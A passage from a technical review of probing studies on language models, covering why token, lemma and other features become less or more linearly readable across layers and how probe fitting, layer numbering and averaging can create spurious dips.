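If the objective drives the final fall, properties that help to predict the next token should fall less. Voita and colleagues found such a contrast in syntax, using grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with on each side. A verb such as "chased" takes a subject on its left and an object on its right. In the next-word model, information about the left side rose and then fell, while information about what was still to come developed. The objective can therefore produce a single-peaked profile for one grammatical property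 without two stages of syntactic processing.

### Why the token might become readable again

None of this explains the partial recovery between the two falls. Since a position in a causal model mostly can't get information about its own token back from neighbouring positions, the recovery has to come from information already in the vector. Several explanations are possible, but no one has tested any of them directly on the double-dip curves.

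The emerging prediction may reveal the current token. For example, a probe might have to distinguish four equally common words: "United", which is always followed by "States", "Prime", which is always followed by "Minister", and "big" and "large", which have the same continuations. A probe that could read only the prediction would always identify "United" and "Prime" but would have to guess between "big" and "large", so its accuracy would be 75%, compared with 25% by chance. Feedforward steps that turn context into a readable prediction could therefore also raise the score for the current token. These steps occur at about the depth where the score recovers, and if this explanation is right, the recovery should be largest for tokens with distinctive continuations. But predictions are clearest in the last layers, where token identity becomes harder to read again, so this can explain at most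 the recovery.

Late layers may also need information about the current token to finish a word. Feucht and colleagues describe earlier findings of late-layer neurons that seem to turn internal concepts back into tokens. Such a neuron might respond to "st" and promote "rag", the next piece of "straggler". Lad and colleagues likewise speculate that the second half of a model partly mirrors the first. If so, making the current piece explicit again could help the model predict the next one. Information about the current token should then recover mostly at unfinished words. However, token erasure mostly affects the last piece of a word, so there is less to recover at the earlier pieces.

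A more general possible explanation is a switch that Csordás and colleagues found midway through the layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They interpret it as a change from erasing features to strengthening them. The end of erasure would explain why probe performance stops falling. But strengthening alone wouldn't help a newly trained linear probe, because it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

Sharing the embedding matrix between input and output is another possible explanation. Many models, including Gemma models and the small Llama 3.2 models, use one matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. If the input token is "cat" and the final vector still contains its embedding with strength s, that component adds s times the embedding's squared length to the score for "cat" as the next word. Words rarely follow themselves, so the model has to cancel that component or outweigh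 it.

Lys and colleagues found the vocabulary embedding closest to each hidden vector in Gemma 2 2B. In the early layers it was usually the current token, in the middle layers it was often an unrelated string, and in the late layers it was the next token or something similar in meaning. Over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the next token overtook the current one at about layer 17 of 26. Individual tokens differed a lot. In one passage, the vector for "musical" was still closest to its own embedding at layer 20, while the vector for "into" had moved away from its own by layer 7. They describe a similar shift in Mistral 7B and in Llama 3.2 3B, one of the double-dip models, and report no return to the current token. If a trained probe recovers the current token late in the network, the reason is probably not that the original embedding reappears.

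A shared matrix could still produce a recovery in two other ways. First, the token-identity probe matches hidden vectors to the input embeddings, and late layers prepare their vectors for those same embeddings. If traces of the current token become arranged like the embeddings, this probe will do better, even if a classifier with separate weights for each token would not. Second, the model might suppress repetition by writing the current embedding with a negative sign. A signal that passed from 1 through 0 to −0.5 would give a fall and a partial recovery, but the model would still need a hidden copy of the token at the point where the signal is zero.

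Two results count against the shared matrix as a general cause. The word-sense probes in Gemma 3 12B have a similar dip, although they don't use the embedding matrix. Cheng and colleagues' word probes also tended to recover in models with separate input and output matrices, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, though those probes tested for words anywhere in the sentence. The only hint in favour of the shared matrix is indirect. Lad and colleagues found that attention outputs grow relative to feedforward outputs in the final layers of GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, but not in their other models. They speculate that the shared matrix is responsible, but GPT-2 also differs from those models in other ways.

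Some evidence suggests that the tokens themselves also contribute to non-monotonic curves. Haim and McNamee measured how many directions the vectors from 1,000 Wikipedia sequences occupy at each layer. When they used the vectors at a full stop that ended every sequence, the number rose and fell in the early layers and then stabilised. At a nearby position where the tokens differed, the curves were broader and often had several peaks. Variation between tokens may therefore spread over more directions, contract and spread again. But the number of directions also depends on the context, and a token can be easy to identify from only a few directions.

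Probing the state tower of Kim's two-tower models for the current token could narrow the list of explanations, because the vectors in that tower don't have to become predictions. If the valley and the recovery both occur there, neither the emerging prediction nor the need to finish a word can be the main cause. Kim's models also have separate input and output matrices, so a recovery in the state tower would be evidence against the shared matrix as an explanation too.

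### Models without next-token training

Information about token identity can fall and recover with depth without next-word training, as it does in the masked-word model of Voita and colleagues. There it does not fall again in the final layers, presumably because the current word is also the required output. Another comparison is with diffusion language models, which start from corrupted or fully masked text and refine all positions together over many steps, with attention in both directions.

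Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, compared two such models with the same 12-layer architecture and training data but different loss functions. MDLM learns to fill in masked tokens, whereas SEDD learns how much more probable one version of a text is than another. The probe classified film reviews as positive or negative. For each of 2,000 reviews, the researchers made three copies with half of the tokens masked at random and averaged the vectors over all positions at every layer.

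| Layer | SEDD | MDLM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| 5 | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| 6 | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 82.1% | 84.7% |
| 9 | 81.8% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 82.4% | 84.0% |
| 11 | 83.2% | 84.4% |

In SEDD, accuracy stays between 77% and 79% from layer 1 to layer 5 and then climbs above its starting level. MDLM's accuracy rises from the start. With 2,000 reviews, each score has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of nearly 4 points that lasts for five layers is unlikely to be chance. The cross-validation balanced the two classes but apparently didn't keep the three copies of each review together. If copies of one review were in both the training and test sets, the probe could have scored well by recognising the review, which is probably easiest at layer 0. But MDLM would have had the same advantage, and its accuracy didn't drop.

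The loss function alone can therefore create or remove a dip, and a dip can occur without causal attention or next-token prediction. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the SEDD loss first disrupts the separation present in the embeddings and then rebuilds it, but this mostly describes the curve without explaining it. SEDD's profile has no clear second fall, so it isn't a double dip. Unlike token identity in Llama or Gemma, sentiment is a property of the whole review, so any position in SEDD can collect evidence of it from the others.

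Two larger diffusion models showed no dip either. Sentiment accuracy rose from 86.4% to 98.1% in LLaDA 8B and from 88.5% to 98.2% in Dream 7B before levelling off. The published scores cover only seven or eight layers of each model, so there could be a narrow dip between those layers.

Dream is a weak test because it began as the next-token model Qwen2.5 and was trained with diffusion only afterwards. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the vectors. In LLaDA, which was trained with diffusion from the start, neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13. Neither Qwen2.5 nor Dream had this plateau, and Dream's curve closely followed Qwen2.5's.

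These similarities are weak evidence about what a probe could read. If each of 12 steps had a cosine of 0.95 and turned the vector in a new direction, the first and last vectors would have a cosine of only 0.54. The comparison does show that later training with another objective can preserve much of a model's layer-by-layer behaviour. Rizwan and colleagues found a valley in an embedding model with full attention, but that model also began as a next-token model, so the valley may come from that earlier training.

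## Features that stay readable through most of the depth: inflection and human word ratings

To identify a token, a probe must separate it from every other entry in the vocabulary, whereas thousands of words can share a property such as being plural or having a pleasant meaning. Two large studies of such properties found that probe performance stays high through most of the network. One of them also probed the same vectors for word identity, and its tables show that performance on this task dips twice with depth, a pattern left out of its summary.

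### Grammatical form and dictionary form in 25 models

Li and Subramani (final version at ACL, July 2026) trained two kinds of probe on each word. One predicts the word's inflection, or grammatical form, and the other predicts its lemma, the dictionary form that "walk", "walks" and "walked" share. The English data consists of 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives in their sentences, with 7,848 lemmas and eight inflection labels (singular, plural, base form, past, third person, positive, comparative and superlative).

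The linear probes are ridge regressions. With the vectors at one layer as the rows of H, and the labels coded as zeros and ones in Y, the weights are

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀY, with λ = 0.01

and the probe picks the label with the highest output. The formula gives the exact solution in one step, so a low score can't come from training that stopped too early or went wrong. That possibility remained open for part of the token-identity valley.

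In some models, the control probes that Li and Subramani use to calculate selectivity predict random labels for held-out examples with about 90% accuracy. This is possible only if a word keeps the same random label in the training and test data, so the control measures how well a probe can recognise individual words. The table gives linear probe accuracy on English, with the random-label scores for the inflection task calculated from accuracy and selectivity.

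| Model | Labels | Embedding | 25% of depth | 50% | 75% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Inflection | 93.6% | 97.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lemma | 94.4% | 81.7% | 69.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 80.5% | 50.8% | 39.8% | 50.8% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | 91.2% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lemma | 86.4% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |
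| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 87.1% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Inflection | 94.2% | 98.2% | 97.4% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Lemma | 98.0% | 92.8% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | Random | 92.5% | 63.5% | 55.8% | 50.9% | 46.9% |

Inflection is readable at almost every depth. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network, all 20 models with English scores reach 94 to 98%, while always guessing "singular" would give 36%. In the last layer they still reach 91 to 97%. Over the same middle range, the linear scores for Chinese, French, German and Russian are at least 92.8%, and those for Turkish are between 84% and 97%. The Chinese result is weak evidence about inflection because Chinese words barely change form, so the labels mostly separate nouns from verbs and adjectives.

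High overall accuracy could hide a valley in the rarer forms. Comparatives and superlatives make up only 1.3% of the English test words, so a 40-point fall in accuracy on both would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. Overall accuracy also dips slightly in Gemma 2 2B, where the error rate rises from 2.6% at a quarter of the depth to 3.7% at the midpoint, then falls to 2.8%. With about 9,800 test words, this dip is probably more than noise, but it is only about one point, compared with twelve for the lemma probe.

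### A double dip in the lemma scores

Word identity weakens with depth overall, and BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia fit this pattern. In BERT, lemma accuracy falls from 85.8% to 50.7%. But in ten of the 20 models, lemma accuracy recovers between 50% and 75% of depth, and in nine of those it falls again by the last layer. All ten belong to the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families. The recovery is about ten points in Gemma 2 2B but only two in Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence for a recovery in Llama is much weaker. Five depths are also too few to locate where accuracy is lowest before it recovers.

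Gemma 2 therefore shows the same pattern that Rizwan and colleagues found for tokens in Gemma 3, even with a different probe. The ridge regression has separate weights for each lemma and an exact solution, so a double dip can occur without the frozen input embeddings used in their probe and without problems in fitting the probe.

Two proposed causes, sharing one matrix between input and output and compression, don't account for the split between families. Sharing the matrix is neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery, since Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices and recovers slightly, while GPT-2 uses one matrix for both and doesn't recover. As for compression, a single direction holds at least half of the variance at the middle layer in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, which don't recover, whereas OLMo 2 7B needs 310 directions and does recover. The families that recover are newer and differ from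 GPT-2 and Pythia in the amount of training data and several parts of the design, any of which could matter.

Training contributes to the overall decline. Li and Subramani probed pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B and found higher lemma accuracy in early checkpoints than in late ones, while inflection accuracy hardly changed.

Lemma accuracy at the embedding depends on how the tokenizer splits words, because the probes read a word's last token, which may be only an ending. For Russian, lemma accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B rises from 31.5% at the embedding to 96.0% at a quarter of the depth, presumably because attention has by then added information from the earlier tokens of the word. A small model trained only on Russian, whose vocabulary should contain more whole Russian words, starts at 89.6% and declines steadily. The same property can therefore start near its maximum in one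 model and near its minimum in another, and produce either a double dip or a curve with an initial rise.

### Whether a nonlinear probe removes the valley

Li and Subramani fitted the small nonlinear network at the same layers, which directly tests whether the valley is a loss of information or only of linear readability. The result differs between models. At the midpoint of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the linear probe identifies 61.0% of lemmas and the nonlinear one 90.1%. At three-quarters of the depth, the linear score rises to 65.4%, but the nonlinear score falls to 88.6%. The small linear recovery in this model therefore looks like a change in how the lemma is encoded.

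In Gemma 2 2B, the nonlinear probe's score also dips, from 86.8% to 73.2%, before recovering to 81.2%. The dip doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a wider probe might still recover it. The nonlinear probe isn't strictly more powerful than the linear one. It passes its input through 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of lemmas, while the linear probe uses all 2,304 coordinates. In the last layer, the nonlinear probe scores 50.6%, 22 points below the linear probe.

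Li and Subramani are wary of the nonlinear gains because the nonlinear probe also does better on random labels, which suggests memorisation. This objection is weak for word identity, because the link between a word and its lemma number is about as arbitrary as a random label, and a probe can memorise such links only if it can tell the words apart.

### Few answers, or systematic ones?

Inflection has eight labels and the lemma task has thousands, which suggests a simple reason for the difference. Suppose that each wrong label has a small, independent chance p of outscoring the correct one. With K labels, the probe is right with probability

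accuracy = (1 − p)^(K − 1)

If p rises from 0.001% to 0.01%, accuracy with eight labels stays above 99.9%, while accuracy with 7,848 labels falls from 92.5% to 45.6%. A layer that makes the vectors slightly less distinct could therefore greatly reduce accuracy in choosing among many words while barely affecting the choice among a few forms.

The random-label task tests this explanation by replacing the eight inflections with arbitrary groups of words. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on this task falls from 80.5% to 39.8%, rises to 50.8% and falls again to 43.6%. Evidently, having few labels isn't enough to prevent a double dip.

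Inflection seems to stay readable because its labels are systematic. If plural nouns differ from singular ones along roughly the same direction, a probe can use that direction for every noun, even nouns it has never seen. A layer can then scramble the details that distinguish "cats" from "dogs" without changing the plural direction. Random labels have no shared direction, so a probe for them must rely on those details. The number of classes may still make a valley deeper, as the formula suggests, but its effect is secondary in the data.

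This also makes selectivity an unreliable measure for locating a valley. Because the control task depends on word identity, subtracting its accuracy removes much of what the lemma probe measures. In Gemma 2 2B, lemma selectivity is 3.6, 13.2, 13.6, 16.1 and 12.8 points across the five depths, so the valley at the midpoint disappears. For inflection, the subtraction creates a dip. Inflection accuracy is nearly flat, but selectivity is 13.1, 46.6, 56.5, 46.4 and 51.2 points, falling at 75% of depth because random labels become easier to predict there.

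### Steering in compressed layers

A readable feature may still be hard to change. Li and Subramani tested this by adding a steering vector to the vectors of 1,000 test words and measuring how far the linear classifier's prediction moved towards the chosen inflection. For inflection i, the steering vector is

s_i = μ_i − λ · (average of μ_j over the other inflections)

where μ_i is the average vector of words with that inflection and λ now sets how strongly to subtract the others. In most models the average change in predicted probability was between 0.9 and 1.0, but in the Qwen2.5 models it dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 at some layers. Li and Subramani connect this with compression, because one direction holds at least half of the variance in the middle of the smaller Qwen2.5 models. Probe accuracy stayed high in those layers.

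Compression at the midpoint is only loosely connected to the drops. GPT-2 and Pythia are just as compressed there as Qwen2.5, but the paper reports the largest drops for Qwen2.5. DeBERTa v3 Large, an encoder that needs 133 directions at the midpoint, has a sudden drop at about 75% of depth. The steering formula may also contribute. If all the averages share a component m, then s_i contains (1 − λ)m, which vanishes only when λ is 1. The experiments used values of λ up to 100. With λ = 5, steering adds −4m, and where m is large this can push a vector well outside the range on which the classifier was fitted.

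Massive activations could also distort the averages. The largest values among the probed words reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, even though Llama's first token is known to have an enormous vector. This is probably because the first token is a start marker in Llama but the first word of the sentence in Qwen. A few such words could dominate both the variance and the average for an inflection. Excluding them would show how much of the steering problem affects ordinary words. The experiment changes a classifier's prediction but doesn't test whether the model then writes a different form.

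### Fifty-eight properties of word meaning and use

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed for numerical values instead of labels. Most of their 58 properties come from experiments in which people rated words for pleasantness, concreteness or association with touch, or recognised words as quickly as possible. Others, such as word frequency, come from text collections. Their 9,966 English words cover all of these properties as completely as possible, so differences in vocabulary explain little of the difference between profiles.

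For each property and layer, a ridge regression predicts the value y from the word's vector h by minimising

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α|w|²

with α between 1,000 and 10,000. The score is R², the share of the variation in y that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a regression that does no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for one that does worse. Each run used 4,000 random words in five-fold cross-validation, and Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged over ten runs.

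Selectivity for the word ratings is the R² for the true values minus the R² for shuffled values. Unlike in the control for inflection, each word appears only once, so the regression can't learn a word's shuffled value in training and use it again in the test. The shuffled R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, only because of overfitting. Subtracting a negative R² raises the score, so an R² of 0.50 with a shuffled R² of −0.10 becomes a selectivity of 0.60. This increase is larger at layers where the regression overfits more.

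### What context does to the profile

Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained each word's vector in three ways. They gave the model the word alone, put it into the sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or averaged its vectors over 50 sentences from a large web corpus. If a word had several tokens, they averaged the token vectors too.

Context raised median selectivity by 0.112 over isolated words, with gains for all 58 properties. Averaging over real sentences worked somewhat better than using the fixed question. Profiles for isolated words varied more with depth and peaked later, while those for words in context stayed at 80 to 90% of their maximum through large parts of the network.

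In a decoder-only model, the fixed question must help by changing how the model processes the word, because it adds no information about the word. The text before the word is always the same, and causal attention prevents the word's vector from depending on the question mark after it. The question might prompt the model to make the word's meaning more explicit. It also moves the word out of the first position, where a massive activation could dominate the vector in models without a start marker. The encoders also improved, so the change in position can't be the whole explanation.

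Averaging a word's vectors over 50 sentences also reduces the variation from unrelated content. In the one-dimensional double dip described earlier, unrelated content with a standard deviation of 1.52 lowered accuracy to 69.1%. If that content varies independently between sentences, averaging divides its standard deviation by √50, to about 0.21, and accuracy rises to 92.9%. Averaged vectors can therefore have a flat profile even if single-sentence vectors do not. The token-identity probes use single occurrences, so this averaging does not apply to them.

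### Encoders and decoders

The late decline persists when words appear in context, especially in decoder-only models. The last fifth of their layers contains only 0.86% of the best layers for the various properties, compared with 20% if the best layers were spread evenly. Selectivity there averages 0.07 below the best layer. In encoders, the last fifth contains 7.41% of the best layers, and selectivity averages 0.054 below the best layer.

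The size of this contrast depends on which score is used. Without the correction for shuffled values, the encoders' share rises to 29.66%, more than an even spread would give, while the decoders' share falls slightly to 0.52%. An encoder's best layer evidently changes easily when several layers score almost the same. In decoder-only models, the last layers are a poor choice by both scores.

Attention type may not explain the difference between the encoders and the decoder-only models. The five encoders have 304 to 570 million parameters and 24 layers, while the five decoder-only models have 14 to 32 billion parameters and up to 64 layers. The groups also differ in training objective and later fine-tuning, a limitation that Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge. Models vary a lot within each group. RoBERTa Large has a broad profile, but Qwen3 32B's profile has sharp peaks in the middle layers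 and falls steeply towards both ends.

The order in which properties become easiest to read is more stable than the shape of their profiles. Frequency and similar measures of word use tend to be easiest to read early, and emotional, sensory and social properties later. For vectors averaged over sentences, this order correlates above 0.30 between any two models, and above 0.70 for some pairs of encoders and some pairs of decoder-only models. But properties can keep this order whether their curves have one peak, a plateau or a shallow valley.

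A second study of concreteness found a single rise and fall. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* (2026) used human ratings to build four tasks, one contrasting very abstract with very concrete words and three requiring finer distinctions. Probes did well on the extreme contrast even in shallow layers. Across models, accuracy rose quickly, peaked in the middle layers and declined later. The finer tasks are the better test of a profile's shape, because accuracy on an easy contrast can reach its ceiling too early to reveal much about later layers.

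### Where the flat profiles and the double dip meet

The word-rating results don't rule out small valleys. Tikhomirova and Wulff report best layers and average distances from them, and a profile that moves between 80% and 90% of its maximum could still contain a shallow dip. One of their models is Gemma 3 27B, whose family shows a clear double dip for token identity. But a valley as deep as the one for lemmas in Gemma 2 would be hard to miss in a profile that stays within that range.

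The type of property probably matters most. At the midpoint of Gemma 2 2B, the same vectors and kind of regression give 96.3% for inflection and 69.4% for lemmas. Ratings resemble inflection because the regression has to predict values for unseen words, which it can do only if many words share a direction. Whether the lemma score recovers after its first fall depends on the model; it does in Gemma 2 but not in Pythia. The effect of extraction is harder to compare, but Tikhomirova and Wulff found it about as large as the differences between models.

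Neither study varied the extraction method for word identity, and doing so could help explain the valley. Researchers could average a word's vectors over 25 sentences to train a lemma probe and over 25 other sentences to test it, at every layer of Gemma 2 or Gemma 3. If the valley disappeared, unrelated content from the surrounding sentences would be the likely cause. If it stayed, the part of the vector that belongs to the word itself would have to become weaker or change into a form that is hard to decode with a linear probe.

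## Dips produced by the measurement: failed fits, mixed items and misaligned layers

Some dips in probe performance come from the probe rather than the model. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked language models to judge moral dilemmas in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, according to how much the step relied on each. At every layer of Qwen2.5-72B, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict this division from the vector at the step's last token. They measured the error as KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and has no upper limit. The error was lowest at layer 17, where it was 0.137. It exceeded 1 at 23 layers from layer 57 onward and reached 11.77 at layer 78. Huang and colleagues attribute these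 high errors to unstable optimisation and base no claims on those layers.

### Why the late probes failed

A lack of information can't produce errors this large. Always predicting an equal division gives an error of 0.189, and always predicting the average division for that step gives 0.165, so a probe that learned nothing useful from the vectors should have had an error close to these values. KL divergence becomes very large only when a prediction is confident and wrong. In a typical label, the leading theory has about 36 of the 100 points. If a probe gave that theory nearly all the probability, an error of 11.77 would mean that it gave each of the others a probability of about one in a billion.

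Large vectors can cause such overconfidence. The probes used unscaled vectors with 8,192 coordinates and a training method called Adam, which at first changes each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.001, at every step. The score for a theory is the sum of the weights times the coordinates, so one step can change it by up to

0.001 × Σ_i |h_i|

One step changes the score by 0.8 if the coordinates average 0.1 in size, and by 82 if they average 10. Fitting the labels requires scores that differ by only about 1, so on large vectors each step can go far past the target, and the next can overshoot in the other direction.

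Vectors tend to grow with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth factors of 4.3 for GPT-2 small, 1.5 for Gemma 2 2B and 4.4 for Qwen3 8B. Massive activations may add to the problem. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of about 22,000 in a Qwen2.5-32B vector whose median value was below 9. But in Qwen2.5 these values jump in the early or middle layers and then stay high, so on their own they would probably have disrupted the probes well before layer 57. General growth fits the late start better, although the growth factors come from other models.

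The same growth barely affects the model's own computation, because each layer normalises its input first, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out. A layer may therefore be working normally even if a probe fails there.

Overfitting is another possible cause, and the training error would help to distinguish it from failed optimisation. The probes had 1,400 training vectors, from 350 scenarios with four steps each. This is fewer than the number of coordinates, so a linear probe can generally match the training labels almost exactly at any layer. A high training error at layer 78 would therefore show that the optimisation failed, while a low one would mean that the probe had memorised its training items. Memorisation is less likely because the researchers stopped training according to the error on separate validation items.

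The failure also weakens Huang and colleagues' suggestion that Qwen establishes ethical information early. They contrast Qwen's best layer among those that did fit, at 21% of depth, with Llama-3.3-70B's best layer, at 78%. But the failed probes cover the depth where Llama peaks, so a similarly late peak in Qwen could not have shown up. Llama's peak is also broad, with 26 of its 81 layers within 0.005 of the best error.

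This failure was obvious in the KL divergence. An overconfident probe can still rank the right answer first fairly often, so an accuracy profile might have shown only a moderate dip at the same layers.

### When one recipe doesn't fit every layer

Researchers usually train the probes for all layers with the same settings. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, describes a single recipe with a learning rate of 0.01, 50 passes through the data and no penalty on large weights. The same settings don't give equally good fits if the scale of the vectors changes between layers.

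Small coordinates cause the opposite problem from large ones, because training can end before the weights are large enough. Suppose a feature appears in one coordinate, as ±1 at one layer and ±0.05 at another, and the probe needs scores of ±2. The weight must reach 2 at the first layer, which takes about 2,000 steps of 0.001, and 40 at the second, which takes about 40,000 steps. With 1,400 training vectors in batches of 32, 100 passes give only 4,400 steps. The probe would do well at the first layer and poorly at the second, although the coordinate identifies the feature perfectly at both.

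A gap between a probe's AUROC and its accuracy can reveal an unfinished fit. When a probe is trained to separate true from false statements, AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained such probes. On simple artificial statements, the linear probe for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 1.00 but an accuracy of 93.3%, because it ranked the statements almost perfectly but put the cutoff in the wrong place. Longer training, or a cutoff chosen on validation data, would probably recover most of the missing accuracy.

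A fixed penalty can create a whole valley. Suppose a coordinate holds s·y without any noise, where y is +1 or −1, and a ridge regression with penalty λ predicts y from n examples. Its prediction is k·y, with

k = n s² / (n s² + λ)

R² = 1 − (1 − k)²

Let n and the penalty λ both be 1,000. If s is 3 in an early layer, 0.3 in a middle layer and 1 in a late layer, R² is 0.99, then 0.16, then 0.75, even though the coordinate identifies y perfectly at all three layers. A similar effect could occur in Gemma 7B, which shortens its ordinary token vectors in the early layers and lengthens them again later. The penalty of 0.01 that Li and Subramani used for their lemma probes is too small to cause this, since k would stay above 0.999 throughout the example. Accuracy is less sensitive than R² to this shrinkage because the prediction k·y still has the right sign. With several coordinates of different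 sizes, however, the penalty also changes their relative weights in the probe.

Rescaling every vector to length 1 is a quick check for effects of overall size. If a dip disappears after rescaling, the size of the vectors caused it. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes performed almost equally on raw vectors and on vectors of length 1, while probes on the length alone were near chance for every concept tested.

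The token-identity probes of Rizwan and colleagues are less prone to this problem because they score tokens by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on a vector's length.

### Layer numbers and the last layer

For a model with L layers, the widely used Hugging Face software returns L + 1 sets of vectors, numbered 0 to L. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) checked the code for Llama and Qwen2 and found that entry 0 is the embedding, entries 1 to L − 1 are the raw residual stream, and entry L is the last layer's output after the final normalisation. Tsatsos drops the embedding and counts from 0, so "layer 17" in that paper is entry 18. A researcher who keeps the embedding would call entry 17 "layer 17".

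Misnumbering the layers by one shifts a whole curve sideways, which can't create a dip but can distort a comparison between curves. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best layers for relations and for analogies are centred only 2.5 layers apart, so a shift of one layer would be a large part of the difference. Plotting the embedding as its own labelled point makes the numbering clear.

The mismatch can be larger in other designs. In Mamba, a recurrent model, each block returns its own output separately from the residual stream, which doesn't yet include that output. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that using the returned stream alone amounts to reading one block too early. The resulting vector differed from the correct one by 31% of the correct vector's length in the middle of the model and by over 90% at either end. A profile made this way would be most distorted in its first and last layers,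 where an initial or final fall would appear.

The final normalisation can produce a jump at only the last point of a curve, because the earlier points come from raw vectors. The second fall in the lemma profile of Gemma 2 2B depends on the last layer alone, so that measurement is worth repeating with the vector from just before the final normalisation.

The failed Qwen2.5-72B probes can be used to test the vector-size explanation. If their 81 entries come from this software and are numbered 0 to 80, there are 24 entries from 57 onward, but only 23 probes failed. If vector size caused the failures, the probe that did not fail should be the one for entry 80, the only entry with normalised vectors.

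### Token positions, ceilings and random seeds

Changing the token position, or how positions are averaged, can change the shape of a profile. Averaging the vectors of all image patches removes most of the information about where things are, so *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) also averages the left and right sides separately and joins the two results. If only the full average shows a dip for "left or right", the averaging is the likely cause. For text, plotting each position separately before averaging can reveal the same problem.

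When many layers score close to 100%, the choice of best layer becomes arbitrary. In the true-or-false experiment, the nonlinear probe for Llama did best at layers 14 to 17 on the three natural-language datasets and at layer 28 on the artificial statements. Aiersilan attributes the shift to a run of late layers that all reached an AUROC of 1.000. Jiang found similar ties in small models trained to track nested brackets. Wherever a single layer had to be named, Jiang took the earliest one within 0.5 percentage points of the maximum.

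A ceiling can also hide a valley. If the scores for both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their means, in units of that spread, is

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A fall in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.990 looks trivial, but it means that d′ has dropped by a quarter, from 4.37 to 3.29. The same proportional drop starting from d′ = 1.5 would lower AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79. Harder examples or a measure without a ceiling, such as d′ or the log probability of the correct label, make dips at different heights comparable.

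Random seeds affect which items go into the training set, the probe's starting weights and the order of training. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) show how to check their influence in *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading*. They trained separate decoders for the embedding and each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to match a reader's brain activity to the vectors of the word being read, and repeated this with five different divisions of the data. When the decoders used one short stretch of EEG at a time, four of the five curves peaked at layer 1 and the fifth at layer 2, and the average correlation between curves was 0.95. They also argue that a real effect should change smoothly with depth, because neighbouring layers hold very similar vectors. A dip at a single layer that moves or vanishes with the seed is therefore probably noise.

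Averaging over seeds before looking at each curve can be misleading. If half the seeds peak at one layer and the other half peak at a distant layer, the mean curve has two peaks even though each run has only one.

### Two peaks from items with one peak each

The same thing can happen with the items in a test set, even if the probes fit perfectly. Suppose half the items are easiest to classify at layer 5 and half at layer 15. For an item with its peak at layer c, let the chance of a correct answer at layer ℓ be

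50% + 45% · exp(−(ℓ − c)² / (2w²))

where w sets the width of the peak.

| Layer | Items peaking at 5 (w = 2.5) | Items peaking at 15 (w = 2.5) | Average (w = 2.5) | Average (w = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.1% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| 10 | 56.1% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 77.3% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 95.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 56.1% | 53.0% | 63.9% |

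When the peaks are narrow, the average has two peaks with a valley at layer 10, although no single item's curve has one. When the peaks are wide, the average has only one peak. For equal groups with curves of this shape, the average has two peaks only if the groups' peaks are more than 2w apart.

Averaging can also create a double dip, but only if some items become easier to read at later depths, because an average of falling curves also falls. Suppose a probe scores 98%, 60%, 50% and 45% at four successive depths on 80% of words, and 10%, 10%, 70% and 20% on the other 20%. The average is about 80%, 50%, 54% and 40%, which falls, partly recovers and falls again, even though the first group only declines and the second has a single late peak.

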